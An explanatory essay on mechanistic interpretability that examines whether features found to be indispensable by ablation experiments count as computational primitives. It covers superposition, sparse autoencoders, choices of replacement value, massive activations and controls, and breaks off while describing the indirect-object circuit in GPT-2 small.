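# When an indispensable feature counts as a computational primitive in a neural network

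## Features, directions and computational primitives

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. They study the numbers inside the network as well as the outputs themselves. One standard experiment is an ablation. Researchers find a pattern in those numbers that tracks a recognisable property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in French. They then replace the pattern with something that carries no information about the input and leave everything else unchanged. If performance falls, the pattern looks indispensable, but it may not be a *computational primitive*, meaning a variable or operation that is part of the network's computation and has no smaller working parts at the chosen level of description.

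### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each *neuron* in the layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, which training has fixed, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a layer with two neurons receives (2, 1). The first neuron has weights 1 and 1, so its sum is 3. The second has weights 1 and −3, so its sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The layer's *activation* for this input is the list (3, 0). An activation can be treated as a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron, and real layers have thousands of neurons.

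Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, follow Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in treating the stream as a shared channel from which every component reads and to which it adds its output. A transformer layer has two kinds of component. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately, much as in the example above. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

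h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

If a token starts the layer as (1, 0), attention adds (0, 2) and the MLP adds (2, 2), the residual stream holds (3, 4). Later layers receive only this sum, without a record of what each component added.

### Directions

In the simplest arrangement, each property would have its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for red and another only for a left-facing curve. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look at directions instead. A direction is a vector of length 1. Multiplying it entry by entry with an activation and adding the results gives the distance the activation extends in that direction. For the activation (3, 4), this is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 in the direction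 (0.8, −0.6). If the first direction tracked French, the layer would hold a strong French signal without having a neuron dedicated to French.

The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from such cases. Barez and colleagues say that a direction φ represents a concept if the extent of the activation along φ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and if adding or subtracting multiples of φ changes the network's behaviour accordingly. The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts are represented this way, while the strong version is that all of them are and that any activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with weights that depend on the input.

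The weak version has considerable support. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) can read off a wide range of properties, and adding a single direction often steers a model's output as intended. Representations that curve, or that spread over several interacting directions, are evidence against the strong version. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right on this evidence.

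A successful probe shows only that information is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Elazar and colleagues in which how easily a property could be extracted did not correlate with its importance for the task. This is the main reason for following a probe with a deletion test.

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks represent many more than d features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied small ReLU networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present in most inputs, a network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped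 the other three. As the features became sparser, so that each was absent from most inputs, the network represented more of them, eventually all five, but with interference between them.

Five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart and numbered in order, illustrate interference. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two far directions read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves only feature 1 positive. If features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, and the same step sets both to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is off, reads 0.62 and stays positive. The scheme is useful only if features are rarely on together, which is why sparsity matters so much.

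Large-scale superposition in large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when features do not outnumber neurons, so such neurons are weak evidence for superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold many sparse features in superposition, one might recover them by learning a long list of candidate directions and allowing each activation to use only a few. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list,

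z = σ(W h + b),

where W and b are learned numbers and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to exactly zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, ĥ = Dz, with one column of D for each entry of z. An entry together with its direction is a *latent*, and the full set of directions is the *dictionary*. Training looks for the W, b and D that minimise, on average over a large sample of activations,

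‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

If h is again (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the SAE can rebuild h perfectly with 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. The values in z sum to 7 or 5 respectively, so with λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, and training favours using the third latent alone. Lowering its coefficient to 4.95 reduces the loss very slightly more, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises. Researchers call this bias shrinkage, and some newer designs avoid it by keeping only the k largest entries of z and dropping the penalty on their size.

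Counting the non-zero entries of z would measure sparsity more directly than the standard penalty, but the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. The columns of D must have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty without becoming sparser, by halving every entry of z and doubling every column.

Requiring sparsity makes an SAE's reconstruction less accurate. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical discussion of these methods, observes that without this requirement an SAE could reconstruct h almost perfectly, because z is so much longer than h, but the result would be useless for interpretation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) mentions a dictionary with about 34 million entries for activations at the middle of a single model. Perhaps more importantly, neither term in the loss depends on what later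 layers do with the activation. An SAE can therefore find a sparse description of a layer's activations, but other evidence is needed to show that the network computes with the items in that description.

### The comparison with a compiled program

The idea that a neural network has primitives draws heavily on software. A compiled program is a long string of machine instructions without comments or variable names, which reverse engineers try to turn back into something a person can follow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's weights to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

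Variables matter because a reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone reverse engineering a program must first work out which stretches of memory belong together as one variable. Olah considers the equivalent task in a neural network, dividing activations into independently understandable pieces, to be arguably the central task of interpretability. Nobody can check a network on every possible input, since the space of inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. People can understand large programs through a description in variables and operations, which is far shorter than a list of cases.

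Programs tend to store information in whole bytes because processors have instructions that act on bytes. Similarly, ReLU acts on neurons one at a time, which may make features more likely to line up with single neurons, though often they do not.

The comparison with a compiled program is imperfect because no one chose the network's variables. A programmer chose those of the original program, so there is a fact about what they were even after compilation has stripped their names. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce its errors, which does not guarantee that the network implements a tidy program.

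### Three meanings of "feature"

Lawrence Chan, a former mechanistic interpretability researcher, distinguishes three ways people in the field use the word "feature". When asked for a definition, they tend to say that features are the computational primitives of the algorithm the network implements. In practice they usually use the word more loosely, for a salient property of the input that the network represents in a form researchers can manipulate, with sensible effects on behaviour. Much theoretical work just assumes the features. The toy networks with five features, for example, were given them as inputs, so researchers didn't have to ask whether they were the right ones.

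Chan objects to the first answer because the primitives may not belong to a unique clean algorithm, and researchers might fail to find or understand one if it existed. As far as he knew, every feature that could securely be called a true primitive came from a toy model trained on an algorithmic task. Even in the best-known of these, a network for modular addition, researchers revised their account of one component more than once. On the computational reading, primitives also need not match familiar concepts. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that a network could work entirely by manipulating atomic variables in superposition even if many of those variables meant little to a human.

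In their survey, Barez and colleagues use "feature" in the manipulable sense, to mean a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects it. They warn that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of the ways the model represents refusal, or only part of that representation.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a looser definition, counting any function that assigns one number to each input as a unit, so that it can cover neurons, directions and SAE latents. This suits the paper's purpose of scoring verbal explanations. As a definition of "feature", it would be too broad for Olah, because any mixture of features would also be a feature. A car detector seems to pick out something that a car-and-cat detector does not, and he wants a definition that distinguishes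 the two. He suggests defining features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, or as whatever a network would dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons, but admits that these definitions are fuzzy.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find a different ambiguity in the word "feature". It sometimes refers to something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to something in the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the *vehicle* of a representation and what it stands for the *content*. An ablation always acts on a vehicle, but researchers name the vehicle after its supposed content, and their conclusions from an experiment can be right about one and wrong about the other.

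From here on, "feature" means a property that the activations represent, usually as a direction, whether or not it is a primitive.

### Red and blue, eggs and cubes

Chan proposes that features lie on a spectrum from pure memorisation through case analysis to true primitives. His example is a network that classifies the object in an image as a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Researchers study it on twenty images. Suppose that one layer represents colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to choose the word. On the colour axis, red is +1 and blue is −1. On the shape axis, cube is +1 and egg is −1. A red cube is then at (1, 1), a blue egg at (−1, −1), a red egg at (1, −1) and a blue cube at (−1, 1).

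The natural description of the layer has two features, colour and shape. In the software comparison, this amounts to recovering the program's actual variables, and one could make the description true by setting the weights by hand. A description with four features also fits, one for each kind of object, with a direction pointing to each corner. This is case analysis, which sorts the inputs into classes within which the network behaves alike and then describes each class. At the extreme, a description with twenty features, one per image, amounts to a lookup table and still gives the right answer for every image in the set.

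An SAE may not learn latents for colour and shape. Other properties, such as a furry surface or slight translucency, may influence the answer a little and can push the four clusters out of their common plane, so that two directions no longer reconstruct the activations well. Four object latents might then give a better and sparser reconstruction, since each image would activate one latent instead of two. Chan thinks it is not implausible that an SAE would go from two latents to four and eventually to twenty as it widens. This is a conjecture about a toy case, although SAE latents in real models do split as dictionaries grow.

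Ablation doesn't give the natural count either. In the hand-built version, where colour and shape are the only variables, deleting the diagonal direction that points to "red cube" moves both red cubes and blue eggs to (0, 0). The next layer then receives the same input for both, so performance falls even though the program has no red-cube variable.

The coarser descriptions still have some use, and Chan says he once dismissed them too quickly. If the network treats all red cubes alike, a tester can check four classes instead of every image. Memorised items are the right features where the network has memorised something, as it presumably has with celebrities' birthdays. Case analysis is probably weak at predicting how a network generalises. If a network computes colour and shape separately, the four-object account may not predict how it responds to a purple egg.

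So Chan recommends asking what computation the network implements and which components would appear in a compact description of that computation suited to the purpose at hand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats mechanistic explanation as relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples. But this relativity has limits. The weights in the hand-built network compute certain variables whatever anyone's purpose, and the case for calling something a primitive has to draw on facts of that kind.

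### From "cannot be removed" to "primitive"

Researchers seldom write out the reasoning that leads from an ablation to a primitive. For a feature F it runs roughly like this:

1. Removing F lowers performance.
2. So the network uses F.
3. So F, as the researchers have drawn it, is the thing the network uses.
4. So F is a basic unit of the computation.

The first line reports a measurement, but what was measured is open to doubt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the dependence of results on measurement as underlying all its other principles. How far performance falls can depend on what researchers replace F with, which inputs they test and which score they compute.

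Concluding that the network uses F assumes that the loss comes from missing information. The loss might instead come from the edit itself, if the edited activation is unlike anything the later layers received in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists such off-distribution interventions among the main limitations of the field. Later components can also partly make up for an ablated one, as in cases Hu and colleagues describe, and the measured effect then mixes F's contribution with the network's response to its absence.

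Researchers picked out this direction with a particular method, and other directions might have passed the same test. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, an experiment identifies an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Their running example is refusal. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses, researchers can claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism.

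Even a direction that the network uses may not be "basic". It could have working parts of its own or be a fragment of a larger unit, and we can know that it matters without knowing which operation it takes part in. Hu and colleagues propose that researchers treat the choice of unit (neuron, feature or circuit) as a hypothesis to test alongside their others. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition at all, since biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without declaring any one level the real one. If they are right, line 4 can be true only relative to a level of description, which an ablation does not determine.

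## Removal: what an ablation does and what the loss of performance measures

Deletion can distinguish information that a network uses from information that only a probe reads. For example, if a direction in a layer tracks sentence length but no later computation uses it, deleting that direction doesn't change any output.

### Readable information and used information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this kind of test on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context. For each of six linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech or whether it begins a phrase, they trained a linear classifier to identify the property from the activations BERT uses to predict words. They then deleted the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better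 than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
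| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to read, but deleting them did no harm. Joshi and colleagues cite the lack of correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but it rests on only these six properties, which are too few to establish much. The last row shows why the control matters. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 of them leaves very little information of any kind, and most of the loss in performance would have happened whichever directions were deleted. The part-of-speech results are much more convincing.

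Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the inputs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than deleting random directions did. An ablation that has no effect on one set of inputs therefore doesn't prove that the network never uses the information.

A direction can also matter for a probe but not for the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studies language models' errors on medical questions. Deleting three directions out of 4,096 cut a classifier's accuracy at sorting the errors from 51.4% to 25.8%, while deleting random directions had no effect. But when the researchers fitted the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another, the drop was only 0.2 points, because the original directions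 reflected chance patterns in the sample. Adding the directions to the activations also did not reliably change the model's answers.

### Interpretable neurons and important neurons

An influential early study asked whether the neurons people find easiest to interpret are also the ones a network most needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each neuron in several image classifiers a selectivity score,

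(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is its average activity on its favourite class of image and b its average on all the others. A "cat neuron" that averages 9 on cats and 1 elsewhere scores 0.8. They then clamped neurons to zero one at a time (or, in convolutional networks, whole feature maps, which apply one detector across the image) and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, concluded that easily interpreted neurons, such as those that respond to cats, were no more important than confusing ones. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095. In a network that classified small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, which means that more selective feature maps tended to matter less, mostly because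 of the early layers.

This is good evidence against inferring a neuron's importance from a clear response pattern. It is weaker evidence about features in general, because the score measures selectivity for whole classes. A neuron that detects fur would respond to cats, dogs and bears, so it would score low even though it is easy to interpret. Morcos and colleagues caution that they did not measure selectivity for features. Deleting a single neuron can also understate its role, since other components may partly make up for its loss.

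The same experiments showed that the damage from deleting neurons depends on how the whole network has solved its task. As the team deleted more neurons, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. In language models, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) picks out the 1% of units most associated with each grammatical phenomenon and replaces their values with averages. Accuracy fell by 7.88% on average, against 5.82% for random units, which is not a large difference for units chosen because they looked relevant.

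### The choice of replacement value

To remove a unit direction v from an activation h, researchers measure how far h extends along v and subtract that much of v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

If h = (2, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·h = 4.4, and subtracting 4.4v from h gives h′ = (−0.64, 0.48), which is orthogonal to v. Later components may write the direction back into the residual stream, so one subtraction is often not enough. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) repeats the subtraction at the input, middle and output of every layer.

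The formula sets the extent along v to zero, but one could set it to any other number c by adding cv to the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, require only that the replacement carry no information about the current input. Several common methods meet this condition:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs.
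- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant gives the lowest average loss on the task, usually found by gradient descent.

Counterfactual ablation instead takes the replacement value from a closely matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. This is less disruptive, but the replacement can still carry information about the original sentence, so the removal is only partial.

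Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can increase the loss. *Deletion* removes information that later computation needs. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that the network processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A measure of importance should capture deletion with as little spoofing as possible, and they argue that optimal ablation comes closest. They prove that no other method that removes all information about the input can give a smaller expected loss than the best constant, which is the replacement optimal ablation uses. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, the expected loss is an average of the losses from each possible constant, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

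They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So on this task, most of the measured "importance" of a typical component depended on what replaced it.

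A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1, and the next layer reads it with weight 1. If we replace it with a constant c, the expected squared error in what the next layer reads is

(10 − c)² + 0.1².

Zero ablation gives 100.01. Mean ablation gives 0.01, which is also the optimum here. Resampling gives 0.02 because the original value and its replacement vary independently. The feature looks ten thousand times more important under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

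Both numbers are correct, because the two ablations remove different things. Zero ablation removes both a component's average and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads. The next layer in the example depends on a value near 10, but that value carries almost no information about the input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and treats every replacement value as a dose of the component, and zero as neutral only in special cases.

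Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation, as Morcos and colleagues found when they clamped feature maps. This can happen when features are sparse. Suppose a feature is 10 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and a later neuron fires whenever the feature exceeds 0.5. Under zero ablation, the neuron never fires, so it is wrong on 10% of inputs. Mean ablation sets the feature to 1, a value it never normally takes, so the neuron fires on every input and is wrong on 90% of them.

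### Massive activations

Real language models contain something close to the feature with mean 10. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in two fixed dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,556.8 over a hundred texts, with a standard deviation of 141.0, while the median size was about 0.2.

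Setting just four massive activations to zero, in the layer where they first appear, raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. (A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among five tokens.) Average accuracy on a set of question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing four activations of ordinary size had no effect. But when Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to their means instead of zero, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. They concluded that massive activations act as biases, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds regardless of the input.

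Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both interventions on a wider range of models, this time putting the usual start-of-text token first. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text include these:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
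| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Mean ablation is generally harmless across models, but zero ablation makes performance collapse in only some of them. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse.

Attention is part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues observed that once massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that hold them, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that zeroing the three columns of attention weights that read the massive coordinates weakened the sink, while zeroing three random columns had almost no effect. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that eliminating the sink entirely hurt performance, but moderately weakening it improved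 results.

In the software comparison, a massive activation looks more like a constant than a variable. LLaMA2-7B can't function without it, yet the small changes in its value from one text to the next seem to make no difference. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one entry in the input of a particular MLP block. When that entry passes a certain level, it triggers them. A researcher who relied on zero ablation alone might think such a constant carries much of the network's information.

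### Damage to other features

Even with a sensible replacement value, the edit may reach beyond its target. Let u and v be two feature directions with cosine 0.3 between them, and suppose only the feature along u is on, with strength 1. Removing v gives

h′ = u − 0.3v,

and reading this along u gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The u feature has lost 9% of its strength, although nobody meant to touch it. Removing a direction that the network doesn't use can do harm in the same way if it overlaps with one that the network does use.

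A single loss of 9% may not matter much, but such losses add up. If ten directions are perpendicular to one another and each has cosine 0.3 with u, removing all ten leaves a reading of only 0.10. Experiments that delete dozens or hundreds of directions, as in amnesic probing, are especially prone to this problem.

If networks represent features in superposition, some overlap between features is unavoidable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that removing any set of directions should do some damage. Researchers should therefore compare the damage with that from removing an equally large random set at the same layers, rather than with zero.

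### States the network never reaches

The activations of different neurons depend on the same input, so many combinations of values never occur. For example, a network might have a single input x and two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x). At x = 3 their activations are (3, 6), and at any x the second is twice the first. Zeroing the first neuron produces (0, 6), which no input could produce. If a later neuron computes ReLU(second − 2 × first), it normally outputs 0 for every input, but after the ablation it outputs 6. The network's behaviour after the ablation then reflects its reaction to an impossible state, which may have little to do with what the first neuron normally contributes.

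Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, proposes *coherent counterfactual ablation*, which stays among the attainable states by changing the input instead of editing the neurons. At each step, the method looks for the smallest change to the input that lowers all the chosen neurons at the same rate, then runs the new input through the unmodified network. It continues until the chosen neurons reach zero. In the example above, it would lower x from 3 to 0. Both neurons would end at zero, and the later neuron would stay silent throughout.

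Bleher records which other neurons change along the path. If a neuron changes with the chosen group, he takes this as evidence that they jointly encode something. He tested the idea on small networks that sort points in the plane into four quadrants. In a hand-built network with a known computation, the earliest links correctly joined the neuron for a quadrant to the two neurons that detect the signs of the coordinates there. However, randomly initialised networks produced maps of links about as large and complex as those of trained networks, so the size of a map doesn't show that training created the structure. The path can also get stuck where a ReLU switches on or off, even if a fully ablated state exists elsewhere.

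Coherent counterfactual ablation has a more basic limit as a test of necessity, because it can't separate what one neuron contributes from what its neighbours contribute when they respond to the same input. Those links in the hand-built network run both ways between the quadrant neuron and the earlier detectors. Editing a later neuron can't affect an earlier one, but changing the input changes both. The method avoids impossible states by changing the input, so it doesn't keep everything else the same.

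### Necessary components that are not specific

A component may also be necessary for so many tasks that removing it reveals little about any one of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this for *circuits*, sets of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, school science questions and the Mary-and-John task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every component affected the answer and kept the 10% with the largest effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

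Li and Subramani did this at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model. At the fine level, they were individual MLP neurons, more than 229,000 per model. Li and Subramani then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they zeroed a random set of components of the same size and type.

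Coarse circuits were consistent across examples. For the median model and task, 88.6% of the components that mattered on an individual example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 3.9% for neurons. On most tasks, zeroing a coarse circuit also reduced performance more than zeroing its random control, so by the usual standard these circuits passed the test.

Li and Subramani next measured a *specificity gap*, which is the drop in accuracy on a task when they ablated its own circuit minus the average drop on that task when they ablated the circuits of the other five. For coarse circuits, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points under one method of scoring components and 5.4 under another. Removing the circuit for Boolean logic, for example, hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition did. Neuron circuits had gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, although ablating the one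 for the Mary-and-John task did not change accuracy on that task.

Addition was a partial exception at the coarse level. When the researchers ablated only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. They also tried latents from sparse autoencoders on one model. These were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they did not combine the strengths of the two levels.

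In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink that sent 7.9 times more attention to the start of the text than to the body of the prompt. These components seem to be general-purpose. They could still be primitives, since a program may call the same routine from everywhere, but naming them after a single task would be misleading. A researcher who had tested only addition could have called any of the 17 an addition component, and the random control would not have revealed the error.

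### Controls for a removal claim

Random directions are the most common control, but removing one changes the activations very little, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the network represents. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions captured between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in the activations, while random ones averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. A fair control should match the target in the share of activity it removes as well as in the number of directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges that its control matched only the number of directions and used just one random set.

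In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept at about 2,550 times the median rate for random directions. This ratio is less impressive than it seems, because almost any direction with a substantial share of the activity would probably beat a random one by a wide margin. A harder comparison is with a direction that the same procedure produces when it should find nothing. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization* fits such a direction to shuffled labels, and *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* ablates a direction that had already failed its validity check.

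A random control is also uninformative if it leaves the output untouched. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoided this problem. It fitted a direction for a type of divergent response on half of its examples, then did the same with the other half. Removing the fitted direction cut the number of such responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one split and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers each time.

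Testing an ablation on inputs it should not affect guards against a different error. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for latents that detect ungrammatical sentences, across thirteen grammatical phenomena and six models. If such a detector makes a model assign low probability to ungrammatical sentences, deleting it should make those sentences more probable and leave the probability of grammatical ones almost unchanged.

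Deleting the candidate latents often raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than deleting random latents did, but the candidates mostly failed the other requirements. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, deleting them raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Only one phenomenon in one model met all the requirements with statistical significance. If Hardy and Padó had tested only ungrammatical sentences, many of their candidates would have looked like violation detectors.

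Finally, researchers should repeat the removal with more than one replacement value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compares the damage from zero and mean ablation across several language models. The correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose units average close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are well away from zero. This fits the earlier example with mean 10, and it means that checking a unit's average is an easy way to tell when the choice of replacement value will matter. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation, so their finding about specificity is less likely to be a side effect of zeroing.

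The method of scoring the damage needs the same scrutiny. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave their choice of metric and reference inputs implicit, although both can change the result. For example, if an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy doesn't change, because the right answer is still the most probable.

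## Necessity: how indispensable parts and real units come apart

In an ablation study, a component is *necessary* for a behaviour if performance falls when researchers remove it and leave everything else unchanged. Even a careful removal, with a sensible replacement value and a fair control, does not show whether the component is a unit of the computation. Performance can fail completely when researchers remove something the computation merely depends on, and it may barely change when they remove a real unit.

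### Two functions with known inputs

The difference between indispensable parts and real units is easiest to see when nobody disputes what the units are. For example, the functions max(a, b) and a·b each have exactly two inputs. Suppose a = b = 5, and removing an input means setting it to zero.

| Function | Nothing removed | a removed | b removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
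| a·b | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either input alone leaves the maximum unchanged, while removing both eliminates it. The product is lost when either input is removed. If we took each loss as a measure of that input's contribution, a and b would each contribute nothing to the maximum and everything to the product, even though both functions treat their two inputs alike.

The joint loss minus the two single losses measures *interaction*. It is 5 − 0 − 0 = 5 for the maximum and 25 − 25 − 25 = −25 for the product. For a + b it would be 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, so single removals describe a sum completely, but this isn't true of most other functions, many of which neural networks compute.

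The result also depends on which inputs researchers test. At a = 5 and b = 3, removing a lowers the maximum by 2, while removing b still doesn't change it. If a and b were equal on every possible input, one could reasonably call them two copies of a single variable. Researchers who test only inputs where a and b are equal can't tell whether they are copies or separate variables.

### The indirect-object circuit

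Language models contain something like the maximum. The best-known case is the Mary-and-John task, properly called *indirect object identification*. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does it. In their example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities. The margin on this task is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 examples, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

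One can solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues matched these steps to groups of *attention heads*. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has twelve heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it reads and what it passes on from them. Some heads respond to the repetition of "John", others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John", and the *name movers* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads.

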